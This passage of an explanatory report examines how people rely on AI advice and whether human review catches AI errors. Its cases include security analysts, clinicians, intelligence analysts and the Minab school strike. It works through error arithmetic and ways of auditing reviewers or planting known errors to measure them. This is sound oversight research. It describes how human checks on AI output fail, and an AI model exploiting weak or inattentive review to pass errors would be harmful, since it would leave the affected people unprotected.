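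The results roughly fitted this prediction. The researchers scored each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI, and estimated how often people with different scores would change their answers after AI advice. The estimate rose from 20% at the lowest score to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% at the highest. People also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds.

But these figures count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. A fall from 25% to 16% could mean that knowledgeable people resisted more bad advice or ignored more good advice. The top of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale that ran up to about 0.9, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. These results therefore don't show that a short course on AI will make an organisation's staff overrely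 on it.

### What security analysts ask a model

Far less evidence comes from analysts at work. The most detailed field study is *LLMs in the SOC* (security operations centre), by Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025). It examines 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024.

The analysts mostly used the model for explanations and for help with writing. About 31% of queries concerned computer commands, often in the form "what does this do?", 22% were requests for help with text such as incident reports, and 11% concerned code. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of queries. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts preferred evidence that would help them decide for themselves.

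This would be a sensible way to use a tool whose verdicts the analysts could seldom check, but there are other explanations. Company policy barred them from giving the model confidential data, and the model had no access to the company's internal systems. It therefore often lacked the information needed for a verdict, so analysts had less reason to ask for one.

An explanation can also contain a verdict. When analysts asked what a command did, the model often inferred its purpose and pointed out suspicious behaviour. An analyst who reads that a command is "commonly used for routine maintenance" may close the alert without asking whether it was safe. The researchers classified the analysts' questions but not the model's answers, and they had no data on whether the answers or the analysts' decisions were correct. The 4% therefore measures how analysts worded their requests and could be consistent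 with either good or bad reliance on the model.

Use grew from fewer than 10 queries a day in the first months to over 30 in early 2024, mostly because of 11 heavy users. This growth doesn't show that the analysts had learned when the model was right, and the same is true of the programmers who let a coding agent run for longer.

The logs show how a few analysts reacted to errors. Of thirteen people who used the model for only a month or two, nine showed no sign of frustration, but one stopped after two wrong answers in a row and another after the model refused a request. Of six people who used it lightly for four to eight months, two encountered apparent errors and kept using it. These are the errors that the researchers could spot from the logs, but an analyst who received a plausible but wrong explanation of a command would have had no reason to complain or stop.

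All 45 analysts volunteered, and the study covers one company and one old model. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study*, a summary by the Australian research agency behind the work, says the next phase will use two years of data and compare the logs with analysts' own accounts. That should show more about how the analysts' habits change, but researchers will still need a record of which answers were right to tell whether the analysts' reliance is calibrated.

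*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) summarises another study, which did examine the model's output and involved 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries written by a language model alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors, while those that people and the model wrote together took less effort and were easier to read. An analyst who knows the incident can correct a flawed summary, but a manager who reads nothing else can't tell what it leaves out.

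### Confident answers on unfamiliar tasks

The eSentire analysts rarely asked a model for verdicts, but an experiment with less experienced people suggests what can happen when a model gives its verdict. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people to identify phishing emails, which try to trick readers out of passwords or money. Another 24 people, who studied or researched cybersecurity but were not professional analysts, looked for intrusions in tables of network traffic. Each person worked both alone and with a language model.

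With the models' help, people on average wrongly flagged fewer genuine emails and missed fewer intrusions. But they accepted a model's suggestion more readily when it sounded confident, whether or not it was right. They also relied on the model more in the intrusion task, which was harder and less familiar.

Relying more on advice when a task is hard makes sense if the adviser is better at it than you are. But people also find it harder to spot the adviser's errors on hard tasks, and they then go by a confident tone instead of the evidence they can't assess. The same thing may have happened with the consultants, who had to judge a reasonable-seeming answer to a problem the model had misread.

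The comparison between the two tasks is weak, however. The researchers used a small model, Llama 2, for the emails and the much stronger GPT-4 for the intrusions, so people may have relied on GPT-4 more because it gave better answers. They had also told GPT-4 to treat every event as potentially malicious unless there was convincing evidence against it, so people who followed it would have missed fewer intrusions even if their own judgement had not improved. Each person judged only two samples of network traffic without the model and then two with it, so practice could also explain some of the gain.

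Tariq's participants differed from the eSentire analysts in skill and had to give a verdict on every case. The two studies are consistent, because skilled analysts may mostly ask for explanations when they choose their own questions, while less skilled people may defer to a confident verdict when they need one. Nobody has tested whether the analysts would have resisted a confident wrong explanation of an unfamiliar command.

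### Data and arguments about intelligence work

In military intelligence, the best data come from a small experiment in Germany. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, asked 30 people to prepare a briefing for a military leader from 50 news articles. Some of the participants, chosen at random, used deepCOM, a tool based on a language model that answers questions with references to its sources, summarises articles and labels the people and places in them.

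The articles concerned the 2017 sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, a town in Syria. The United States and its allies said the Syrian air force had dropped the gas, while Syria, Russia and Iran said conventional bombs had hit a store of the gas held by insurgents. Every article contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", but only about a third were directly useful. Participants answered questions, citing at least one source for each, and then estimated how likely various statements were to be true.

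Under time pressure, the people with deepCOM produced better assessments, and their probability estimates were closer to those of experts. They were no more confident in their sources than the people without it.

This is evidence that the tool helped, but not that people knew when to rely on it. Those who had the tool may have done better just because they found the useful articles sooner. The experiment compared people with and without the tool, but didn't test whether they treated its right answers differently from its wrong ones. Expert opinion is also a weaker standard than a known outcome, because experts can repeat mistakes in the reports they read, though it may be the best standard available for a disputed event. Nitzl and colleagues see limits to AI where information is ambiguous or contradictory, which is common in intelligence work. One of them works for Aleph Alpha, a German AI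 company.

Other concerns about intelligence analysis rest on argument. One is that a model can influence an analyst before there is any answer to accept or reject. If an analyst asks for possible explanations of a troop movement and the model lists four, the analyst may weigh those four carefully and never think of a fifth. The usual measures of reliance would not detect this influence, because the analyst hasn't followed any advice.

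Analysts who use the same model may also drift towards the same mainstream interpretation. Intelligence agencies use dissent and devil's advocates to expose weak reasoning, and these work less well if everyone starts from the same draft. Junior analysts may learn less if they take their questions to a model instead of a mentor. These arguments are plausible, and the table of shared errors shows why weaker dissent would matter: five analysts who agree because they consulted one model provide little more evidence than one analyst. But the deepCOM experiment tested none of these arguments, and they don't show how often the problems occur.

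### The school in Minab

A strike in the war with Iran shows how hard it can be to establish what part AI played in an error, even when the error is public. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US missiles hit a primary school in Minab. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Iranian state media reported 182.

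US forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines data about possible targets and helps staff plan strikes. It does in minutes work that used to take hours or days. The White House said the US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

Early reports, including Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited sources who blamed people. Satellite images had shown new walls and a separate entrance at the school, but reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the site was military unless they compared new images with old ones.

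Later reports assigned AI a larger role in the strike on the Iranian school. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who blamed outdated satellite images, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, EconoTimes says. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military had missed a note identifying the building as a school. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026).

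These accounts may not conflict. If the software and its reviewers both relied on a record that listed the school as part of a naval base, the bad data would have led both to the same error, and their agreement would not have been further evidence that the target was valid. If reviewers had current images but didn't look at them because the software had recommended the target, that would be overreliance. Public reports don't establish which happened, or whether a slower process without AI would have caught the mistake. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but that would be true in either case.

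It is also unclear whether a language model was involved. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

The error became known because children died and reporters investigated. If a missile hits an empty warehouse that a database wrongly lists as an arms depot, the analysts who approved the target may never hear that they were wrong. Even a full account of Minab would therefore be little help in estimating how often such errors occur.

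That account has not appeared. Investigators submitted findings to US Central Command in April, but an official told reporters that the case needed further examination because the failures went back years, according to Egypt Independent. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would withhold them until at least after the 3 November elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon still had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

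## Whether human review works as a safety backstop

After the Minab strike, David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. Organisations often give a similar assurance about their own AI tools, saying that a person reviews the output, so the model's errors won't do harm. This makes the reviewer a backstop, the last check people rely on to stop an error. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), a critique of the practice, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output.

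The claim that review makes a deployment safe rests on six premises:

- A person looks at each output.
- Any error is visible to that person.
- The person's mistakes are independent of the model's.
- The person stays vigilant as the model improves and errors become rare.
- The person has the time and authority to object.
- The person does not spoil outputs that were correct.

None of these has to hold perfectly for review to be useful. But the further they fall short, the fewer errors review removes, and it may add more errors than it removes.

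### The arithmetic of review

Let e be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, c the catch rate (the share of these that the reviewer corrects) and f the false override rate (the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils). Then:

- Error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The left-hand part counts errors that the reviewer misses, and the right-hand part counts errors that the reviewer introduces. Review lowers the error rate only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f. Here are two cases, each with 1,000 outputs:

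| | Weaker model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| AI error rate (e) | 10% | 2% |
| Catch rate (c) | 60% | 30% |
| False override rate (f) | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong outputs before review | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 60 | 6 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 18 | about 20 |
| Wrong outputs after review | 58 (5.8%) | about 34 (3.4%) |

Review removes almost half of the weaker model's errors, but it makes the better model's output worse. A reviewer who spoils 2% of correct outputs would have to catch 98% of the better model's errors to break even.

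The condition is equivalent to e > f ÷ (c + f). For a reviewer with a catch rate of 60% and a false override rate of 2%, the break-even point is an AI error rate of about 3.2%. If a new version of the model has an error rate below that, the same reviewer, performing as well as before, starts to do more harm than good. Brook, the contract reviewer who switched at random, was exactly at break-even.

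The formula's most serious limitation is that it counts all errors equally. With the better model, the reviewer corrects 6 errors and introduces about 20. If the corrected errors were fatal drug doses and the new ones were clumsy sentences, the review was worthwhile. Review reduces total harm as long as the corrected errors would have done, on average, more than about 3.3 times as much harm as the introduced ones. But a reviewer can also catch a good share of the errors and prevent almost no harm, as when a doctor fixes the spelling in a patient message but misses the signs of a blood clot.

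The formula also leaves out the cost of the reviewer's time and any delay to the work. It holds c and f constant, although both depend on the reviewer, the task and how often the model is wrong.

### How accurate the model has to be

If reviewers catch few errors, the model itself has to be accurate enough. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, used a simulation to estimate how accurate. Its main equation is:

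- Error rate = probability that the nurse follows the AI × share of the AI's advice that is wrong

For a novice nurse on a complex task, the AI had to be correct about 89% of the time to keep the error rate below 10%, and 78% of the time to keep it below 20%. For a nurse with ten years' experience on a simple task, 81% accuracy was enough to keep the error rate below 10%.

These thresholds are weak evidence about nurses. Tajima used experiments in which members of the public predicted the results of speed dates to estimate how reliance rises with the AI's accuracy, and chose the effects of experience and complexity on theoretical grounds. At 89% accuracy, the simulated novice follows the AI about 94% of the time and so catches only about 6% of its errors. The result is then close to a truism, because a reviewer who hardly ever intervenes can keep the error rate below 10% only if the AI is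 wrong no more than about 10% of the time. Tajima describes the figures as illustrative.

The main equation also assumes that nurses are always right when they don't follow the AI. A second version drops this assumption. If R is the probability of following the AI, A is the AI's accuracy and p is the nurse's accuracy alone, then:

- Error rate = R(1 − A) + (1 − R)(1 − p)

In this version, the nurse is as likely to follow bad advice as good advice, so they lower the error rate only if they are more accurate than the AI. If a novice nurse is right 80% of the time when working alone, the combined error rate is about 11.2%, slightly higher than the AI's own 10.6%. Reviewers who are less accurate than a model need some ability to tell which of its outputs are wrong in order to improve on it.

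### Results across many experiments

Experiments suggest that people often can't tell when to rely on an AI that is better than they are at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the analysis is close to a test of human review.

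To compare different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation (how much they typically vary). If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

| Performance of people with AI | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
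| The same comparison, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same comparison, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI's help. But where the AI outperformed the person, the two together did worse than the AI alone.

One experiment in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis shows how much the task matters. Participants worked with an AI that was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. On hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. On birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. From these scores, participants must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors on birds (17 of every 27). On hotel reviews, they must have changed at least 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones (4 of every 73), and more if they corrected any of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest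 that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since built a self-updating meta-analysis of generative AI, in which AI agents find the papers and extract the results. The October 2026 edition, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments measured the AI's performance alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so the data may contain undetected mistakes.

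Both analyses compare human-AI combinations with the human or the AI alone, whichever did better, which is a demanding standard. An organisation that has decided to use an AI tool needs to know whether human review improves on the tool alone, and results vary too much between experiments to answer that for a particular case from an average. The studies also measure average performance, but a reviewer could lower the average slightly and still prevent the few most damaging errors.

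Clinical evidence on language models is thinner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies published by June 2025. In the two that used combined scores for diagnosis and management, clinicians with a model scored about 5 percentage points higher than clinicians without one. But a new study's result would be expected to fall anywhere from 32 points worse to 41 points better. In studies that also tested the model alone, adding a clinician did not always improve on the model's performance. A larger review, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, covered 52 clinical studies of medical AI in general and found that teams rarely combined the full strengths of the human and the AI.

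Doctors may be getting better at using good advice from AI. In the 2024 trial of GPT-4, the model alone far outscored the doctors who had access to it. *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes a 2026 trial with 70 US physicians that found a much smaller gap. Physicians without AI scored 75%. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who saw it after forming their own scored 82%, and the AI alone scored 87%. The AI's lead over the assisted physicians could have been due to chance. This suggests that doctors need not make a good model's results much worse, but it isn't evidence that they made the model safer.

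### Looking at each output, with time and authority to object

Many laws require a person to take part in a decision but not to examine anything. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as the EU's data protection law does. An agency can avoid such a rule, at least as worded, by having an official click "approve" on every case. Another 14 documents stress that officials are free to disagree with the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

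Reviewers may not have time to check every output properly. If a proper check takes four minutes and a reviewer has an average of one minute per output, they can check only a quarter of the outputs. If they catch 60% of the errors in those, they catch only 15% of errors overall.

Organisations may not need to review every output if they know which outputs are riskiest. Suppose half of all errors fall in the riskiest quarter of outputs, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors in what they check. Reviewing only that quarter would then catch 30% of all errors, in about the time it takes to review a random quarter. But language models often make errors in outputs that look routine, which makes the riskiest ones hard to identify.

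Even a reviewer who spots an error may be reluctant to object. Toro-Tobon describes a specialist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and harmful treatment. Overriding it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and taking the blame if the lump turns out to be cancer. A doctor in this position may order a biopsy despite believing the AI is wrong. More training in spotting AI errors would not help here, because the doctor already recognizes the error.

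Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that lists four conditions for effective review: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical way to intervene. Hospitals and firms can provide all four. But the lawyers who filed false citations usually had full authority to remove them, so these conditions allow reviewers to catch errors but don't ensure that they will.

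In *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh (2026) calls human review of medical AI "symbolic reassurance", partly because clinicians work under constraints that rule out serious scrutiny. The law professor W. Nicholson Price II also argues that current oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

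### Errors that a reader can't see

A person can read every word of a document and still be unable to tell that something has changed. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 language models on long editing jobs in 52 fields, from accounting to music notation. They gave a model a real document and asked for a reversible change, such as splitting a ledger into separate files by expense type. They then asked it, in a new session, to undo the change. A perfect model would reproduce the original, so any difference between the original and the result was damage from the editing.

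After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, three leading models of the time had lost an average of about 25% of the content, as measured by scoring rules written for each field. The average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. The errors were sparse but severe, and they accumulated. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 94.3% after two edits and 71.5% after twenty. Giving four of the models basic tools for reading files and running code made the results slightly worse. Python code was the only field where most models did no damage.

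The study did not test human reviewers, so it doesn't measure how often they catch errors. But it does show the difficulty they would face. Suppose a ledger has 400 entries and an edit corrupts four of them. A reviewer who checks 20 random entries against the original has only a 19% chance of including any of the four. A reviewer who reads the new ledger without the original may see nothing wrong, because an altered amount can still look plausible.

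Software that marks every difference between two versions can make some of these errors visible. This works well when the model was asked to change one paragraph, but poorly when it was asked to reorganise the whole document, because almost everything will have moved. The models tested were the leading ones of early 2026, and newer models may do less damage. Reviewers would then have fewer errors to find, but those errors would not necessarily be easier to spot.

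Another proposal is to have the AI explain its output so that reviewers can spot mistakes in the reasoning. The evidence for this is weak. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations that highlighted parts of the image gave no significant protection. In *AutoAnalysis*, people gained more from AI that explained itself, but the gain was measured against people working alone. Explanations could produce that gain by persuading people to follow a good model more often, without helping them catch a larger share of its mistakes.

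### When the person and the model make the same mistakes

Review works best when the reviewer's errors are independent of the model's. If both tend to get the same cases wrong, as the analyst and the model did with the intercepted documents, the reviewer will catch few of the model's errors by judgement alone.

Models can also pick up mistakes from the people who consult them. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 61 difficult published cases, using 21 settings. Each model first analysed a case alone. It then received the case again with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis.

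When the models had an expert clinician's notes, the share of responses that shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician's list rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. The models also listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, but some of that gain was copying, because the clinician's list contained the diagnosis. When the researchers wrote misleading notes that omitted the correct diagnosis, the models listed it 5.4 points less often on average.

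The models repeated dangerous suggestions too. The misleading notes included steps that a clinician who had missed the diagnosis might recommend, and doctors rated how much harm each step could do. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that could have led to a patient's death, GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting 11%. If a doctor includes a mistaken plan when asking for a second opinion, the model may therefore appear to confirm it.

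These exchanges were simulated. The large differences between models suggest that developers can reduce the problem. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also recovered accuracy lost to misleading notes in the three models tested this way.

The strongest evidence for human review comes from studies in which people and AI make their judgements separately. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI made of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because people and AI made systematically different errors. Human review could therefore be useful, but these groups pooled separate opinions, whereas a typical reviewer reads the AI's answer before forming an opinion.

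Whether reviewers should commit to an answer before they see the AI's depends on whether the organisation wants an independent check on the AI or the highest average score. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* found that clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first. In the 2026 trial with US physicians, the order made no significant difference to overall scores.

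### Vigilance and skill

People miss rare things more often than common ones. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. People had learned to expect nothing and gave up searching sooner, even though the tools were no harder to see. Someone reviewing the output of a very accurate model is in much the same position, because errors are rare.

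Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found a similar effect among professionals in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), an experiment in which 181 recruiters assessed job applications with help from AI. Recruiters with a higher-quality AI spent less time and effort on each application, followed the AI's recommendations more automatically, and made less accurate assessments than those with a lower-quality AI.

A better model can still let fewer errors through when its reviewer catches a smaller share of them, so reduced vigilance alone isn't a reason to prefer a worse model. In the table, the reviewer misses 40 errors per 1,000 outputs from the weaker model and 14 from the better one. The better model makes only 20 errors per 1,000 outputs, so even a reviewer who caught none of them would miss fewer than 40. Ignoring false overrides, a fivefold reduction in errors therefore outweighs any fall in the catch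 rate from 60%. The recruiters' results show that a smaller improvement in the model may not be enough to offset reduced vigilance.

The greater danger is that an organisation will measure its reviewers' catch rate once and assume it stays the same. If it assumed a rate of 60%, it would expect reviewers to miss 8 errors in 1,000 outputs from the better model, when they actually miss 14.

Reviewers can also lose the skill they need to recognise errors. Green cites Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automating part of a job can make the remaining parts harder and erode people's skills. The best-known medical evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń and colleagues. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four centres in Poland began using AI that marks possible growths. Experienced doctors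 found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards.

Critics replied that the study was a before-and-after comparison rather than a randomised trial. The patients may have differed, and the doctors were doing more examinations by then, so fatigue or haste could explain some of the fall. The doctors might also have kept their underlying skill but been less attentive without the AI's prompts, in which case the effect could reverse quickly. The study is a good reason to measure how staff perform when the AI is off, but it can't establish how much skill AI use destroys.

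In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, acute care staff warned that relying on automated systems could erode core skills. One intensive-care doctor said that doctors' skills in examining patients had already declined from one generation to the next. AI can't have caused most of that decline, which would have begun much earlier.

Loss of skill matters most to human review where AI also does the work that used to train reviewers. A junior lawyer who has never researched a point of law without AI may have nothing to compare its answer with. Reviewers could therefore catch fewer AI errors for decades, an effect that an hour-long experiment would not detect.

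### Reviewers who spoil correct outputs

Green argues that people usually override algorithms in the wrong cases. Judges in several parts of the United States see a computer-generated score that estimates the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime if released before trial. Many judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased the number of people in jail. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

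Some of those overrides may have been justified, because judges have to consider things that the score leaves out. But those considerations can't easily explain unequal treatment of people with the same score. Other experiments that Green cites, in which researchers knew the right answers, also found that people were poor at choosing when to depart from an algorithm.

But Green also notes in the same paper that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that estimates the risk to a child. Reviewers therefore often replace correct outputs with wrong ones, but this is not inevitable.

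Some official guidance could make human review worse. Regulators in Europe have warned that if reviewers agree with an algorithm too often, its decisions may count as fully automated. Suppose an algorithm gives yes-or-no answers and is wrong 2% of the time. A reviewer who overrode 10% of its answers to show independence would change 100 in every 1,000. At most 20 of those could have been wrong, so at least 80 of the changes would turn a right answer into a wrong one. The appropriate rate of disagreement depends on the algorithm's error rate, which the guidance doesn't take into account.

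### Who takes the blame

Green argues that requiring human review causes further harm if the review doesn't reliably catch errors. Officials feel safe adopting tools they would otherwise reject, and responsibility moves from the leaders who chose the tool to the staff who operate it.

Green's main example is a man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a faulty facial-recognition match. The companies behind the software blamed the officers for misusing it, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. Yet the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that error rate, even very good reviewers could not have made the system's matches safe to act on by themselves. Out of 100 matches, 4 would be right. If officers kept those 4 and rejected 90% of the wrong ones, they would still accept about 10 wrong matches, so most of the people they investigated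 would be innocent.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this shift in blame to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame in a similar way, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even when the operator had little control over what happened.

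Blaming the reviewer is sometimes fair. A lawyer who signs a brief without opening any of the cases it cites had control over the outcome. A useful test is whether other competent people would have caught the error under the same conditions. In the experiment with AI-drafted patient messages, most of the doctors missed each planted error. If a hospital deployed that system and then disciplined a doctor for sending a harmful message, it would be punishing the doctor for what most colleagues would have done.

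Green's 2021 paper mostly concerns algorithms that produce a score or a match, so its evidence doesn't apply directly to language models. It also leaves open how far better designs could improve human oversight. But the paper's argument about blame applies to any tool whose reviewers miss most errors.

### What review is good for

The case for review is strongest for gross errors. Laban and colleagues illustrate their scoring with a recipe in which 200 grams of butter becomes 800, which a cook would probably notice. Many dangerous mistakes are like this, such as a dose ten times too high or a letter addressed to the wrong patient. A reviewer can catch them in seconds and is unlikely to spoil correct work. If an organisation asks reviewers to stop only obvious and serious errors, their false override rate may fall close to zero, and then almost any catch rate makes review worthwhile.

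A reviewer may also have information that the model lacks. Suppose that in 3% of cases the right decision depends on something absent from the record, such as a patient's remark that they can't afford the medicine. The model will get those cases wrong however good it becomes. If a doctor catches 90% of them and wrongly changes 0.5% of the correct outputs, the error rate falls from 3% to about 0.8%. Most benefits of review shrink as models improve, but this one does not shrink unless models gain access to the same information.

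Most tests of doctors against AI use written cases that give both sides the same facts. The results are good evidence about who reasons better from those facts, but they don't measure who is better at gathering them. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that AI alone can beat people using it on complex reasoning tasks, but points out that such tests don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

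*AutoAnalysis* found that combinations of people and AI did better when they handled different subtasks, which suggests giving them different parts of the job instead of having one repeat the other's work. The paper warns that this is only a correlation, and that experiments which divide the work may differ in other ways. Still, a nurse checking a model's prescription adds more by asking the patient about allergies than by rereading the prescription.

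Review also makes someone answerable for the decision. A patient can ask a doctor to explain a diagnosis, and a court can sanction a lawyer, but neither can do much with a model. This accountability is valuable even when the reviewer catches few errors, because someone has a duty to put things right. But naming a responsible person does not mean more errors are caught unless that person can do something about them. The managers who choose the tool and set the time allowed for each check have more influence over how many errors get through. A rule that holds only the reviewer responsible gives those managers little reason to find out how many do.

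## Oversight that measures and corrects reliance

A manager can't tell from a list of approvals how many errors the reviewers missed. Two hospitals might both require, and get, a doctor's signature on every AI-drafted letter, yet doctors at one could be correcting 60% of the faulty drafts and doctors at the other only 15%. A signature records who accepted responsibility, but for effective oversight the organisation also has to know its reviewers' catch rate and false override rate.

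Knowing how often doctors catch AI errors is useful even when the rate is low. If a hospital knows its doctors catch 15% of errors, it can give them more time, look for a more accurate tool, or stop using AI for letters where a mistake would be dangerous. It would have little reason to do any of this if it assumed they caught 60%.

### Auditing a random sample

The most direct method is a blind audit of finished work. The organisation saves the AI's original output and the version that the reviewer approved, then draws cases at random. An expert who had no part in the case judges both versions against the source material, without knowing which is which or who approved it. The two verdicts sort the cases into four groups:

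| | Approved version right | Approved version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output wrong** | Error caught | Error missed |
| **AI output right** | Correct output kept | False override |

The top row gives the catch rate, and the bottom row gives the false override rate. The sample has to be random because complaints reveal only the errors that somebody noticed. The audit has to be blind because an expert who knows a colleague approved a letter may defer to that colleague, much as reviewers defer to the AI.

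Rare errors make the reviewers' catch rate hard to measure. If 2% of outputs are wrong, an audit of 500 will contain about ten errors. Suppose the reviewers caught six of them. The probability of that result is about 20% whether their true catch rate is 50% or 70%, so the audit can't distinguish between the two. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 26% to 88%.

Estimating the false override rate takes fewer audits because correct outputs are plentiful. If reviewers wrongly overrode 10 of the 490 correct outputs, the rate is 2%, with a confidence interval from about 1% to 4%.

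An audit needs about 47 errors to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a catch rate of 70% from a fixed standard of 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. To detect that new training raised the rate from 50% to 70%, the organisation needs about 93 errors before the training and 93 after it. The number of outputs to audit depends on how often the AI is wrong:

| AI error rate | Comparing with a fixed standard | Comparing before and after a change |
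|---|---|---|
| 10% | 470 outputs | 930 before and 930 after |
| 2% | 2,350 outputs | 4,650 before and 4,650 after |
| 0.5% | 9,400 outputs | 18,600 before and 18,600 after |

Auditing 2,350 outputs at ten minutes each takes about 390 hours. As the model improves, an organisation has to do more auditing to find out whether its reviewers add anything.

Auditors' mistakes can also distort the result. Suppose an auditor wrongly marks 2% of correct outputs as errors. In the sample of 500, this adds about ten false errors to the ten real ones. The reviewers will have left nearly all of these correct outputs alone, so a true catch rate of 60% will look like about 30% (6 out of 20). This is a practical concern, because the physicians who rated visits at Penda Health often disagreed about what counted as an error. A second expert should therefore examine every output the first marks as wrong.

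### Planting errors

An organisation can collect errors faster by adding some of its own. Airport security software already does this by superimposing images of weapons on X-rays of real bags, then telling the screener afterwards that the weapon was artificial. A hospital could put a letter with a known mistake into a doctor's queue and record whether the doctor corrects it.

At one planted error per 100 outputs, a department that reviews 1,000 outputs a week would collect the 47 planted errors it needs in about five weeks. Experts wouldn't have to audit thousands of letters, because the organisation already knows what each planted error is. But planted errors don't measure false overrides, so some auditing is still necessary.

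A planted error that escapes could hurt someone, and several safeguards reduce that risk:

- The software blocks every planted output from leaving the organisation, whatever the reviewer decides.
- The planted outputs concern invented or closed cases, so nobody's treatment or lawsuit depends on them.
- The reviewer sees the correct answer as soon as they finish the case.
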